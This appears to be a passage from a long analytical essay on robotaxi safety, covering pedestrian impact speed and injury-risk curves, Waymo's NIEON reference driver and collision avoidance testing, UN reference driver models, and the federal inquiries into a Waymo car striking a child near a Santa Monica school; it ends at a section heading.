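Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reported that both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. One told CBS they had not seen anyone crossing. Waymo said the pedestrian had been waiting at the kerb and then crossed safely. Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at junctions even without painted lines. Police cited the driver who started the chain of collisions for following too closely, and a spokesperson said there was "no indication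 that the Waymo vehicle caused the crash".

The physical evidence partly supports the police. The car directly behind the Waymo had already stopped when the third vehicle hit it, so at least one driver had enough room to stop.

Fault depends on whether a driver broke a rule or failed to take reasonable care, while causation depends on whether the crash would have happened without a particular action. If a vehicle stops needlessly and is hit from behind, the stop can be a cause of the crash even if the following driver is at fault for leaving too small a gap. The NTSB investigates causes without assigning fault, and NHTSA found that Cruise and Zoox vehicles had contributed to crashes in which other road users ran into them.

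An earlier crash in Chandler, Arizona, is a clearer example. Phoenix New Times reported that a Waymo minivan with a backup driver braked unexpectedly "for no reason" on a road with a 45 mph limit. A pickup travelling at the limit swerved but clipped the back of the minivan. The police officer recorded that the Waymo had "stopped in trafficway" and that the pickup was going too fast for the conditions.

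A stop can also help cause a crash and still be the right decision. In February 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco moved off at a green light, then stopped for a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, and the car behind hit it, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA (reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*). Without the stop, the rear-end crash would not have happened, but the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues would count such a crash as a rear-end collision, not a pedestrian crash, because no vehicle touched the pedestrian.

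## How a fraction of a second changes impact speed and injury

How much a fast response helps a pedestrian depends on how response time affects impact speed and how impact speed affects injury.

### A child 12 metres ahead

Suppose a child appears 12 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 25 mph and can brake at 0.8 g. The table applies the impact-speed formula given earlier and assumes full braking as soon as the response time ends. The last column shows how far the car travels after the impact if it keeps braking.

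| Response time | Impact speed | Distance after impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | None (stops 0.7 m short) | None |
| 0.4 s | 6 mph | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 11 mph | 1.5 m |
| 0.6 s | 14 mph | 2.7 m |
| 0.8 s | 20 mph | 4.9 m |
| 1.0 s | 24 mph | 7.1 m |
| 1.1 s or more | 25 mph | More than 8 m |

The car avoids the child only if it starts braking within 0.36 seconds. After 1.07 seconds, it reaches the child before it starts to brake. Between those two times, the impact speed is:

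v_i = √(2av(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the longest response time that still avoids the collision, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Because of the square root, the impact speed rises fastest just after t₀. A car that responds a tenth of a second too late hits the child at about 9 mph. The increase from 0.97 to 1.07 seconds adds less than 2 mph.

If a car travelling at 25 mph has enough room to stop before reaching a child, the difference in response time between stopping just in time and not braking at all is about 0.7 seconds, or v/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. The latest response time that allows the car to stop depends on the distance to the child. At 15 metres it is 0.63 seconds, which is also the average that Engström and colleagues' formula gives for an attentive driver in an abrupt emergency. With the same response time, the driver would hit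 a child 12 metres away at about 15 mph.

Real brakes take time to reach full force. If they take 0.3 seconds, the car with the 0.3-second response hits the child at about 9 mph instead of stopping in time.

### When a faster response makes no difference

Two cars are travelling towards a child at 25 mph. One responds in 0.5 seconds and the other in 1.0 second. Both stop in time if the child is more than 19.1 metres away. If the child is less than 5.6 metres away, both cars hit the child at 25 mph because neither has started to brake.

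If the child is between 13.5 and 19.1 metres away, the car that brakes sooner stops in time and the other hits the child. Beyond 19.1 metres, both cars stop in time. At distances shorter than 13.5 metres, both hit the child, but the car that brakes sooner does so at a lower speed. The difference in impact speed is greatest at 13.5 metres, where the car that brakes sooner just stops in time and the other hits the child at about 21 mph.

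How much a fast response appears to help therefore depends on which emergencies are tested. The car that responds faster would seem far safer if every test pedestrian appeared about 13 metres ahead, but no safer than the other if they all appeared 25 metres ahead. When a child runs out very close to the car, only a lower speed beforehand can reduce the impact speed.

### How researchers estimate injury risk

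A pedestrian injury risk curve gives the probability of an injury at each impact speed. Researchers start with crashes for which they have both medical records and an estimate of the impact speed, based on evidence such as the car's data recorder or how far the impact threw the pedestrian. They then fit an S-shaped curve to these data.

The most recent US curves come from Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, an IIHS study of 202 crashes between 2015 and 2022. A serious injury (MAIS3+) is one of level 3 or higher on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale, such as a broken bone that protrudes from the skin. For a pedestrian and a vehicle that are average for the sample, the formulas simplify to:

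p(serious injury or death) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.35 − 0.091v))

p(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(8.54 − 0.123v))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h. The average pedestrian was 42 years old, and the sample included nobody under 16.

Estimates of the risk of death vary widely. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) reproduces a widely used formula based on German crashes from 1999 to 2007. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pools 15 studies of pedestrian deaths from several countries. The table gives the values calculated from each.

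| Impact speed | Serious injury or death, Monfort and Mueller | Death, Monfort and Mueller | Death, German formula | Death, Hussain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 20 mph | 19% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 30 mph | 51% | 7% | 7% | 25% |

An older US estimate, from *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011), is also high. Using crashes from 1994 to 1998, Tefft estimated a 20% risk of death for an impact at 30 mph. The risk of death reaches 10% at 23 mph on Tefft's curve and at 31 mph on Monfort and Mueller's. Tefft counted injuries as "severe" from level 4 of the injury scale, so Tefft's severe-injury figures are not comparable with the serious-injury figures above.

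On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk of serious injury reaches 10% at about 15 mph, a common benchmark for a "safe" impact speed. Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment, gives almost the same figure, 25 km/h (16 mph), based on an analysis of crash data.

In the 12-metre example, an adult's risk of serious injury or death would be about 6% with a response time of 0.5 seconds, 19% with 0.8 seconds and 29% with 1.0 second. As the delay grows, impact speed rises more slowly, but each extra mile per hour adds more risk. These effects roughly cancel out, so each extra tenth of a second adds about three to six percentage points to the risk. For an adult, the formula gives a risk of about 3% at 6 mph and 9% at 14 mph, the two impact speeds in Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash.

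### How missing minor crashes distort the curves

Crash databases overrepresent severe injuries because fatal crashes are almost always recorded, while a crash in which a pedestrian is knocked over at 8 mph and walks away may never be reported to police. Some researchers also collect extra severe cases to have enough to study. Curves fitted to such data without a correction overstate the injury risk at any given speed.

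For example, suppose 5% of pedestrians die at a certain impact speed, but a database includes every death and only half of the crashes that people survive. Of every 100 crashes, the database will contain five deaths and 47 or 48 survivors, so the risk of death will appear to be about 9.5%. According to Hussain and colleagues, an earlier review found that older studies put the risk of death at 60 km/h (37 mph) at 80 to 90%, while the review's own estimate was about 20%.

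Researchers can correct for this by giving less weight to the kinds of crash that are overrepresented in the database. In Tefft's sample, 15.6% of the pedestrians died, compared with 8.3% in national records of similar crashes. Without weighting, Tefft's curve would have reached a 10% risk of death at 19 mph instead of 23 mph.

The national records also miss minor crashes, so weighting does not remove all of the bias. Tefft tested the effect of this by assuming that there were 50% more pedestrians with minor or no injuries and 10% more with incapacitating ones. The speed at which the risk of death reached 10% then rose from 23 to 26 mph. Monfort and Mueller also took their weights from police-reported crashes, so their risk estimates are probably somewhat too high as well, especially at low speeds. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (Martin and Wu, 2018) corrected for this more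 directly by weighting French crash data to account for minor injuries that the police had not recorded.

Hussain and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to how quickly the odds of death rise with speed, so they question whether it is necessary. But that comparison misses most of the bias, because recording too many deaths mainly raises the whole curve and has much less effect on its slope. Only five of the 20 studies in their full analysis used weights, which may help explain why they estimate much higher risks of death than Monfort and Mueller do.

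### Why children are different

Injury-risk curves for adults don't predict children's injuries well, because a car hits a child higher up the body. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, a typical car's bonnet edge is about 75 cm above the ground. It usually strikes an adult's legs, and the adult's upper body then swings onto the bonnet. An average US five-year-old is about 108 cm tall, so the same edge strikes much closer to the chest and head.

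Monfort and Mueller's formula would be misleading if applied to a child. It gives younger people a lower risk, so it would put a nine-year-old's risk of serious injury or death at 8% at 20 mph, compared with 19% for the average adult. But it has no term for the pedestrian's height, which is why Monfort and Mueller excluded children.

Even a low-speed impact to a child's head or chest may be dangerous. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children when colliding with personal mobility devices and service robots* found that a child hit at 6.9 mph could suffer a skull fracture and had a 5 to 50% risk of serious injury. At 3.3 mph, it found no sign of such injuries. These devices and robots differ from cars in shape and stiffness, so the percentages do not apply to car crashes.

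A car can also push a child to the ground and then run over them. Someone struck below their centre of gravity tends to roll onto the bonnet, while someone struck above it is more likely to fall forward into the car's path. If they fall forward, the distance the car travels after the impact matters as well as the impact speed. In the 12-metre example, the car travels another 1.5 metres with a 0.5-second response and 4.9 metres with a 0.8-second response.

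A low impact speed does little to protect a child if a wheel then goes over them, and risk curves based on frontal impacts leave out many such cases. Anthikkat, Page and Barker (2013), in *Risk Factors Associated with Injury and Mortality from Paediatric Low Speed Vehicle Incidents*, reviewed 41 studies of these incidents. Common risk factors included the child being under five and the vehicle reversing, and most incidents happened on residential driveways.

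Children's behaviour also leaves drivers less time to respond. In one set of crash records, 43% of pedestrian injuries to children under ten involved a child darting out. A child who runs from behind a parked car at 3 metres per second covers a metre in a third of a second, which is almost all the time the car in the 12-metre example has to start braking. Many of these children will appear too close for even a very fast response to prevent the collision.

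### Tall vehicle fronts

Many US vehicles have much higher fronts than ordinary cars. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, the median pickup's bonnet edge was 109 cm above the ground, about the height of an average five-year-old.

An adult pedestrian's risk of serious injury or death is slightly higher when hit by a pickup than by a car at low speeds, and much higher at high speeds. At 15 mph, the risk was about 9% for the median car and 11% for the median pickup. At 35 mph, it was 52% for the car and 91% for the pickup. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives risks of 30% and 62% at 27 mph, the average speed in its sample.

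For children, the best evidence on vehicle height comes from studies that compare deaths and injuries across vehicle types. *Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more severe injuries…?* (Robinson, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) combined 24 studies of pedestrians and cyclists. *Do Sports Utility Vehicles (SUVs) Cause More Severe Injuries…?* (Goodman, Edwards and Laverty, 2025) analysed British police records from 2004 to 2023. The table shows how much higher the odds of death were when the vehicle was an SUV rather than an ordinary car. Some of the 24 studies also included other light trucks with the SUVs.

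| Age group | Robinson and colleagues, mostly US data | Goodman and colleagues, Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (or all ages in some studies) | 44% higher | 14% higher |
| All children | 82% higher | 77% higher |
| Children under 10 | 130% higher | 209% higher |

The figures for children under ten are less certain. The plausible range for the British estimate is an increase of 92% to 397%, and the US estimate comes from only two datasets. Still, the effect is larger for children than for adults in both countries, as expected if height is the cause. Robinson and colleagues also cite a US study in which each extra 10 cm of front-end height raised the odds of death by 81% for child pedestrians and 21% for adults.

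These studies compare people already injured by a vehicle, so they don't measure how often SUVs hit children. They also don't adjust for impact speed. When Goodman and colleagues adjusted for the speed limit, the driver's age and other factors, the estimated effect grew, but SUVs might still have hit children at different speeds from other cars. An 82% increase can also be small in absolute terms. If a child's risk of death were 1% when hit by an ordinary car, it would be about 1.8% with an SUV.

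US safety ratings have begun to cover pedestrian protection. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*, 102 models from ten carmakers met the new criteria. When NHTSA proposed the tests, Monfort and Mueller pointed out that firing dummy heads and legs at separate parts of a vehicle would give carmakers no direct reason to lower the bonnet edge.

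### How little data there is on children

Few child pedestrians die in the United States each year, so researchers have little data for fitting a risk curve for children. NHTSA's *Children* (2026) reports that 172 of the 7,080 pedestrians killed in the country in 2024 were aged 14 or under. Tefft excluded the 126 children under 15 in his records because only five had died.

*Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrian* (2019) provides one of the few child-specific curves, which estimates risk from impact speed and the child's height. It uses the same 1990s US crash records as Tefft. For a child 138 cm tall, about the average for a ten-year-old, its formula gives a risk of serious injury or death of about 6% at 10 mph, 26% at 20 mph and 66% at 30 mph, assuming the formula takes speed in km/h.

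Those figures conflict with the study's other formula, which covers moderate or worse injuries and gives a risk of 17% at 20 mph and 41% at 30 mph. Every serious injury also counts as moderate or worse, so the risk of a moderate or worse injury cannot be lower than the risk of a serious one. Swapping the speed coefficients in the two formulas would remove the conflict, which suggests a misprint. The risk of serious injury or death would then be about 4% at 10 mph, 11% at 20 mph and 29% at 30 mph. Depending on which version is correct, the child's risk at 20 mph is either well above or well below the 19% that Monfort and Mueller's formula gives for an adult.

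## Testing automated vehicles against a model of an attentive driver

An automated vehicle's collision with a pedestrian can't be repeated with a person at the wheel, so developers simulate the same emergency with a reference driver model and compare the outcomes. The model is a mathematical description of how a specified kind of human driver would respond. Waymo used such a model to estimate that an attentive driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at 14 mph.

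A model of an attentive driver lets developers test an automated vehicle without waiting for crash records, which accumulate slowly. US police record a crash about once every half-million miles, and serious injuries are much rarer, so a company cannot collect enough cases before it launches a service. In the Waymo study *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues add that drivers in serious crashes are often drunk, drowsy or distracted, so performing slightly better than they do is a low standard. A model also responds the same way every time, and developers can apply it to emergencies that have never happened.

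### How NIEON responds, brakes and swerves

NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, uses the formula described earlier to set its response time. The published version of that formula covers only rear-end conflicts. Waymo has also fitted formulas for other kinds of conflict, but Scanlon and colleagues do not give the one for pedestrians.

After the response time, the modelled driver brakes. Deceleration rises by 30 metres per second squared each second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared (about 0.85 g), which takes 0.28 seconds. Waymo took these values from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. The peak deceleration is that of a hard stop, well above the 0.46 g that AASHTO says most drivers exceed.

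In an abrupt emergency, the published formula gives the modelled driver a response time of 0.63 seconds. At 25 mph, the driver needs about 16 metres to stop, including 9 metres of braking.

The NIEON model also allows for swerving. Waymo simulates each emergency three times, once with braking alone, once with braking and a swerve to the left, and once with braking and a swerve to the right. It discards any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object, and uses the best remaining outcome as NIEON's result. A real driver has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out. Most drivers in Johnson and colleagues' simulator experiment crashed when they could not tell which way an oncoming car would go, whereas Waymo's method would have simulated a swerve to each side and kept the better result.

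Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes NIEON as an ideal state for a human driver, always attentive and never tired. According to Waymo, no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes. An ordinary attentive driver can still match it in a single emergency. The published formula gives the average response time for such drivers, so some of them would brake sooner.

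### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

Waymo uses NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, to help decide whether new software is ready to drive without anyone at the wheel. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and its use before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In every test emergency, another road user does something surprising and Waymo's car must respond.

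The test for the two cities contained more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% with a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% with a vehicle. Engineers based the scenarios on crash databases, recordings of everyday driving and Waymo's test drives. For most scenarios, they recorded sensor data on a test track and replayed it to each new version of the software. They simulated the sensor data when a scene was too dangerous or impractical to stage.

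Waymo's earlier scenarios came from its service in suburban Chandler, Arizona. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians and 34% more street parking. Engineers therefore added scenarios to match, including a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd and someone jumping from the back of a double-parked truck into the car's path.

Engineers limited the number of scenarios in which a collision was very easy or impossible to avoid, since the car and NIEON would get the same result. They varied NIEON's response time and checked whether its number of collisions changed. If the number did not change enough in some group of scenarios, they added more scenarios to that group. The test therefore concentrates on emergencies where a fraction of a second matters, such as the earlier example of a child 13.5 to 19.1 metres ahead, so its results cannot be read as crash rates.

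To pass, the car had to do at least as well as NIEON in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and also in all scenarios with vehicles combined and all scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists combined. Waymo compared the number of collisions and serious-injury events. The collision count leaves out impacts while the car was stationary and impacts only to its rear.

A collision counts as a serious-injury event when the predicted risk of a serious injury (MAIS3+) reaches 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo chose a lower threshold for children because its injury curves did not account for age and because the lower part of a vehicle is more likely to strike a child.

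On Monfort and Mueller's curve for adults, the risk reaches 1.5% at only about 1 mph and 10% at about 15 mph, so a 1.5% threshold would count almost any contact with a child. Waymo used a different curve, based on crashes in Changsha, China, so its exact speeds will differ. With a threshold this low, hitting a child at 6 mph and hitting one at 14 mph would each count as one event, although the risk on Monfort and Mueller's curve is about three times as high at 14 mph.

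Waymo also sets a stricter human benchmark for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles by lowering the constant in the response-time formula. Kusano and colleagues do not say by how much.

The simulator runs Waymo's software more slowly than usual by giving each program its 95th-percentile running time from the field, which it exceeds in only 5% of cases. As with He and Shi's figures for Autoware, adding these times together gives a pessimistic total for ordinary driving. This total does not cover the rarest and longest delays, which Waymo addresses through separate requirements.

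To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft dummies for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests did. In most runs, the simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real one, so that the simulation did not overstate the car's performance. Waymo concluded that the simulator gave a conservative estimate of the number of collisions.

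The system met the criteria for both collisions and serious-injury events. In its summary, Waymo describes the system as comparable to or better than NIEON. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the number of collisions for either the system or NIEON, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was.

Waymo also looked for gaps in the test by reviewing 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. A quarter of them, 106, had no equivalent among the existing scenarios, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added new scenarios in response, but the size of the gap suggests that even a very large collection of scenarios can miss common kinds of emergency.

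A more cautious car can also score worse. In one group of scenarios, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The previous software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. A new release braked earlier and harder but had more simulated contacts.

Compared with NIEON, the increase was only one collision. NIEON takes over from the car's own approach, so the new behaviour also changed when the modelled driver began to respond. The human benchmark therefore changes when Waymo changes its car. The release still met the criteria, and Waymo accepted it as the more conservative of the two. That may be the right choice on a real street, where a close pass leaves little margin if the pedestrian speeds up.

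The results date from 2022 and cover roads with speed limits up to 30 mph. Kusano and colleagues expected the method to keep evolving, so the results are weak evidence about the software driving in Santa Monica more than three years later.

### Simulating fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues give actual scores for NIEON, though from far fewer emergencies. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers removed cases that did not suit Waymo's minivan or its service area, then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's system.

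In 52 simulations, the system replaced the driver who had started the conflict. It avoided all 52 crashes because it did not repeat the original driver's action. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of these were rear-end collisions that the driver in front could not have prevented. Of the other 36, it avoided 20 without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. The remaining 16 allowed a direct comparison with NIEON.

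| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| All collisions avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on collisions avoided | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Junction collisions avoided | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system and NIEON, the modelled attentive driver, both avoided every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, so the study provides no evidence that the system responds to pedestrians better than an attentive driver. The system's whole advantage came from junctions, where it responded earlier to other road users turning left across its path. In three of the six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

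The difference in collisions is also small. The two drivers had different outcomes in only two emergencies, and if they were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both would favour Waymo's system. Scanlon and colleagues published the study through SAE in April 2026 with the same 16 conflicts and percentages, so the later publication is not new evidence.

A careful approach avoided 20 of these crashes, and emergency manoeuvres avoided 12. NIEON also benefits from the careful approach, because it starts each emergency with the speed and position of Waymo's car. The 84% figure therefore applies to an attentive driver who has also approached the conflict exactly as Waymo's system would.

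### The reference drivers in UN rules

Regulators also need a definition of a good human driver. UN Regulation 157 governs systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. In many situations, these systems must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the text on the legal database Lexploria. The regulation also sets some limits directly. For instance, the duty to avoid a vehicle that cuts in applies only if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a set reference point.

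The regulation includes two models of this driver, which help to separate crashes that a system should prevent from those it could not. They cover a vehicle that cuts in, a vehicle that changes lane and reveals a slower one, and a vehicle ahead that brakes. Neither covers pedestrians. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, give the models' values for a vehicle that cuts in:

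| Reference driver | When it brakes | Maximum deceleration | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN model 1 | 1.15 s after the other vehicle strays too far from the centre of its lane, if a collision is less than 2 s away | 0.77 g | 0.6 s |
| UN model 2 | When the predicted paths suggest a risk of collision | 0.41 g for a mild risk, 0.61 g for an urgent one | About 0.5 s for an urgent one |
| NIEON | After a time that depends on how fast the evidence builds up | 0.85 g | 0.28 s |

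The 1.15 seconds in UN model 1 consist of 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and a further 0.75 seconds before braking begins. The model ignores sideways movement of up to 37.5 cm from the centre of the lane as ordinary wandering. UN model 2 uses fuzzy logic to grade risk on a scale from 0 to 1, and it brakes harder as the risk grows.

These definitions of a good driver lead to very different stopping distances. With the delay and braking of UN model 1, a car would need about 24 metres to stop from 25 mph, compared with 16 metres for NIEON in an abrupt emergency. An automated vehicle that needed 20 metres would therefore do better than the UN model but worse than NIEON. The comparison is only illustrative, since the UN model was not designed for city streets.

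### Do the UN models behave like careful drivers?

Olleja and colleagues tested both UN models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, the US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another vehicle cut in and the volunteer braked. The researchers left out events that involved distraction. They replaced the volunteer's braking in the reconstructed events with each model's response.

| Outcome in the 38 near-crashes | UN model 1 | UN model 2 |
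|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. UN model 1 failed to prevent three of these 24 crashes. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. The model's fixed response time of 1.15 seconds began only once that vehicle had left the central part of its lane. Real drivers respond faster in more urgent situations, as Markkula and colleagues had found in rear-end conflicts.

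UN model 2 had the opposite fault. It braked more than two seconds before the real driver in five events, and once for a vehicle two lanes away. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, an earlier test on ordinary motorway traffic, found that the model often braked for vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

If the modelled driver is too slow, a system can pass the approval test even though it crashes where careful people would not. But if the modelled driver brakes at the slightest movement, regulators may expect a system to prevent crashes that no person could have prevented.

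The comparison favours the real drivers because the researchers chose near-crashes, which are by definition emergencies in which the driver avoided contact. That choice guaranteed the drivers a perfect record, and Olleja and colleagues recommend testing models on crashes as well. This bias does not explain why UN model 1 so often braked late.

Olleja and colleagues suggest considering NIEON's approach for future benchmarks, but they did not test it. The evidence for NIEON's timing is still limited because the simulator experiments described earlier all involved a vehicle braking ahead.

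### A competent and careful driver without a fixed definition

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules require an automated vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026).

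The new rules allow more than one way to apply that standard. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for interpreting them, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers could apply it using a reference driver, criteria for good driving behaviour or both, and would explain how they did so. The proposal does not presume that any one approach is better. A report in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) says the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

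This flexibility avoids writing another faulty model into a regulation. It also gives each company considerable freedom to choose the model of a human driver that its system must outperform, and the 8-metre difference between the two stops above shows how much that choice can matter. Approval authorities will need to examine the benchmark as closely as the result. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

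### Waymo as both developer and examiner

Waymo built NIEON, chose the scenarios, set the thresholds and ran the simulations. Some of this work requires judgement, such as deciding when another road user's behaviour first became surprising. At 25 mph, placing that moment 0.2 seconds later makes NIEON start braking 2.2 metres further along the road, which makes Waymo's car look better by comparison.

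Waymo's researchers have published the method and fitted the model to recordings of human drivers. They use only NIEON's results, not the car's, to check whether a group of scenarios is difficult enough. They also favour the modelled human by choosing the best of three manoeuvres for it. These precautions reduce the potential for bias, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the full set of scenarios or the scores, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

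The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they occur. Suppose, within one group, the car has five fewer collisions than NIEON in a rare kind of emergency and three more in one that happens ten times as often. The car passes in that group with two fewer collisions overall, but would have more collisions than NIEON on the road. Requiring the car to pass in all 35 groups reduces this problem but does not remove it.

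Kusano and colleagues reply that the test is meant to check that the car can handle emergencies it may reasonably meet, including rare ones, rather than to predict a crash rate. Waymo uses other methods to study ordinary driving, such as running new software through recordings of past trips. Their reply is a fair defence of using the test as a check before launch, but a pass does not prove that robotaxis have fewer crashes than people.

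### Emergency braking, needless stops and approach speed

Neither Waymo study compares Waymo's system with a human whose car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), although almost all new cars in the United States now have it. Adding AEB to NIEON might change little in an abrupt pedestrian emergency, because the published formula already gives a shorter response time than the median car had in Taylor's track tests. NIEON also brakes almost as hard as a dry road allows.

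AEB helps most when the driver is looking away, which the driver modeled by NIEON never does, so leaving AEB out matters more in comparisons with real drivers. Waymo justifies NIEON by arguing that an always-attentive driver is a higher standard than the human population, but Scanlon and colleagues do not test whether that holds for drivers with modern AEB.

Collision Avoidance Testing also only partly measures the drawbacks of braking. Its scenarios contain real conflicts, so it does not measure how often the car stops unnecessarily. Nor does it estimate the risk that a hard stop will lead to a second collision with someone outside the original conflict. Kusano and colleagues say that estimating this risk would require predicting how other people would behave.

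Testing the car only as a responder leaves out even more. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise simulated testing in general for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting overall driving quality. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving well in a critical situation. By that distinction, NIEON tests competence but cannot show whether the car was careful beforehand, because the modelled human starts in the situation the car has already driven into.

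Scanlon and colleagues accept this limit. They separated the approach from the emergency response so that a good approach would not hide a poor response, and they suggest developing a second reference model for the approach. Waymo also says it never relies on collision avoidance tests alone.

In one of the Chandler crashes, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across their path. Waymo's system approached at the limit, so NIEON did too, and the modelled driver could not slow below the speed at which the original driver had crashed. The predicted injury risk was slightly higher than in the real crash. A human who had approached more slowly would have done better than NIEON, but the method does not include such a driver.

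## The Santa Monica crash and the question of approach speed

Most critics of Waymo in the Santa Monica crash question why its car was passing a line of school traffic at 17 mph. Waymo defends how the car responded once a child appeared, but comparing that response with a human driver's from the same starting speed doesn't address the critics' objection.

### What happened on 24th Street

The crash happened at about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, while parents were dropping children off at Grant Elementary School. The fullest official description is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. A Waymo had just dropped off its passenger at the stop sign in front of the school and was empty when it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17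 mph. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

Five cars were queuing in the oncoming lane, to the Waymo's left. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth car through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went round the front of that car and crossed quickly behind the next one, a large SUV (a Chevrolet Suburban). The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

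Other accounts differ in some details. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its inquiry, describes the SUV as double-parked, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. According to a police statement carried by the radio station WHMI, the child crossed outside the crosswalk, away from the guard, and nobody reported injuries. Whether the SUV was double-parked or queuing makes little difference to the argument about speed, because children may get out of a car in either case at drop-off time.

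The car hit the child in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) after leaving a 15 mph zone. Newton infers in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash.

That is possible, but the distance does not prove it. If the car braked for the last 3 metres, it had 9 metres to speed up from 15 to 17 mph. That would take an acceleration of only about 0.07 g, which is gentle even for city driving. The NTSB has not published the car's speed in the 15 mph stretch. Newton also credits the agency with finding that the car did not behave recklessly, but the agency's preliminary account contains no such finding.

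### The two federal inquiries

The NTSB is trying to determine the probable cause of the crash. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, still listed the case as ongoing.

NHTSA, which can order a recall, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26001) on 28 January. This is the first stage of a defect investigation and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

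Neither agency appears to have published its findings by early December. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story of 9 November, mentions the Santa Monica inquiry but reports no outcome. It is mainly about a separate NHTSA inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

NHTSA asked Waymo for evidence that would settle much of the dispute. It requested video starting 30 seconds before the impact, matched to data on the car's speed, acceleration, planned path and predictions of where other road users would go. It also asked how Waymo's cars recognise school zones and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

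### Under 6 mph against 14 mph

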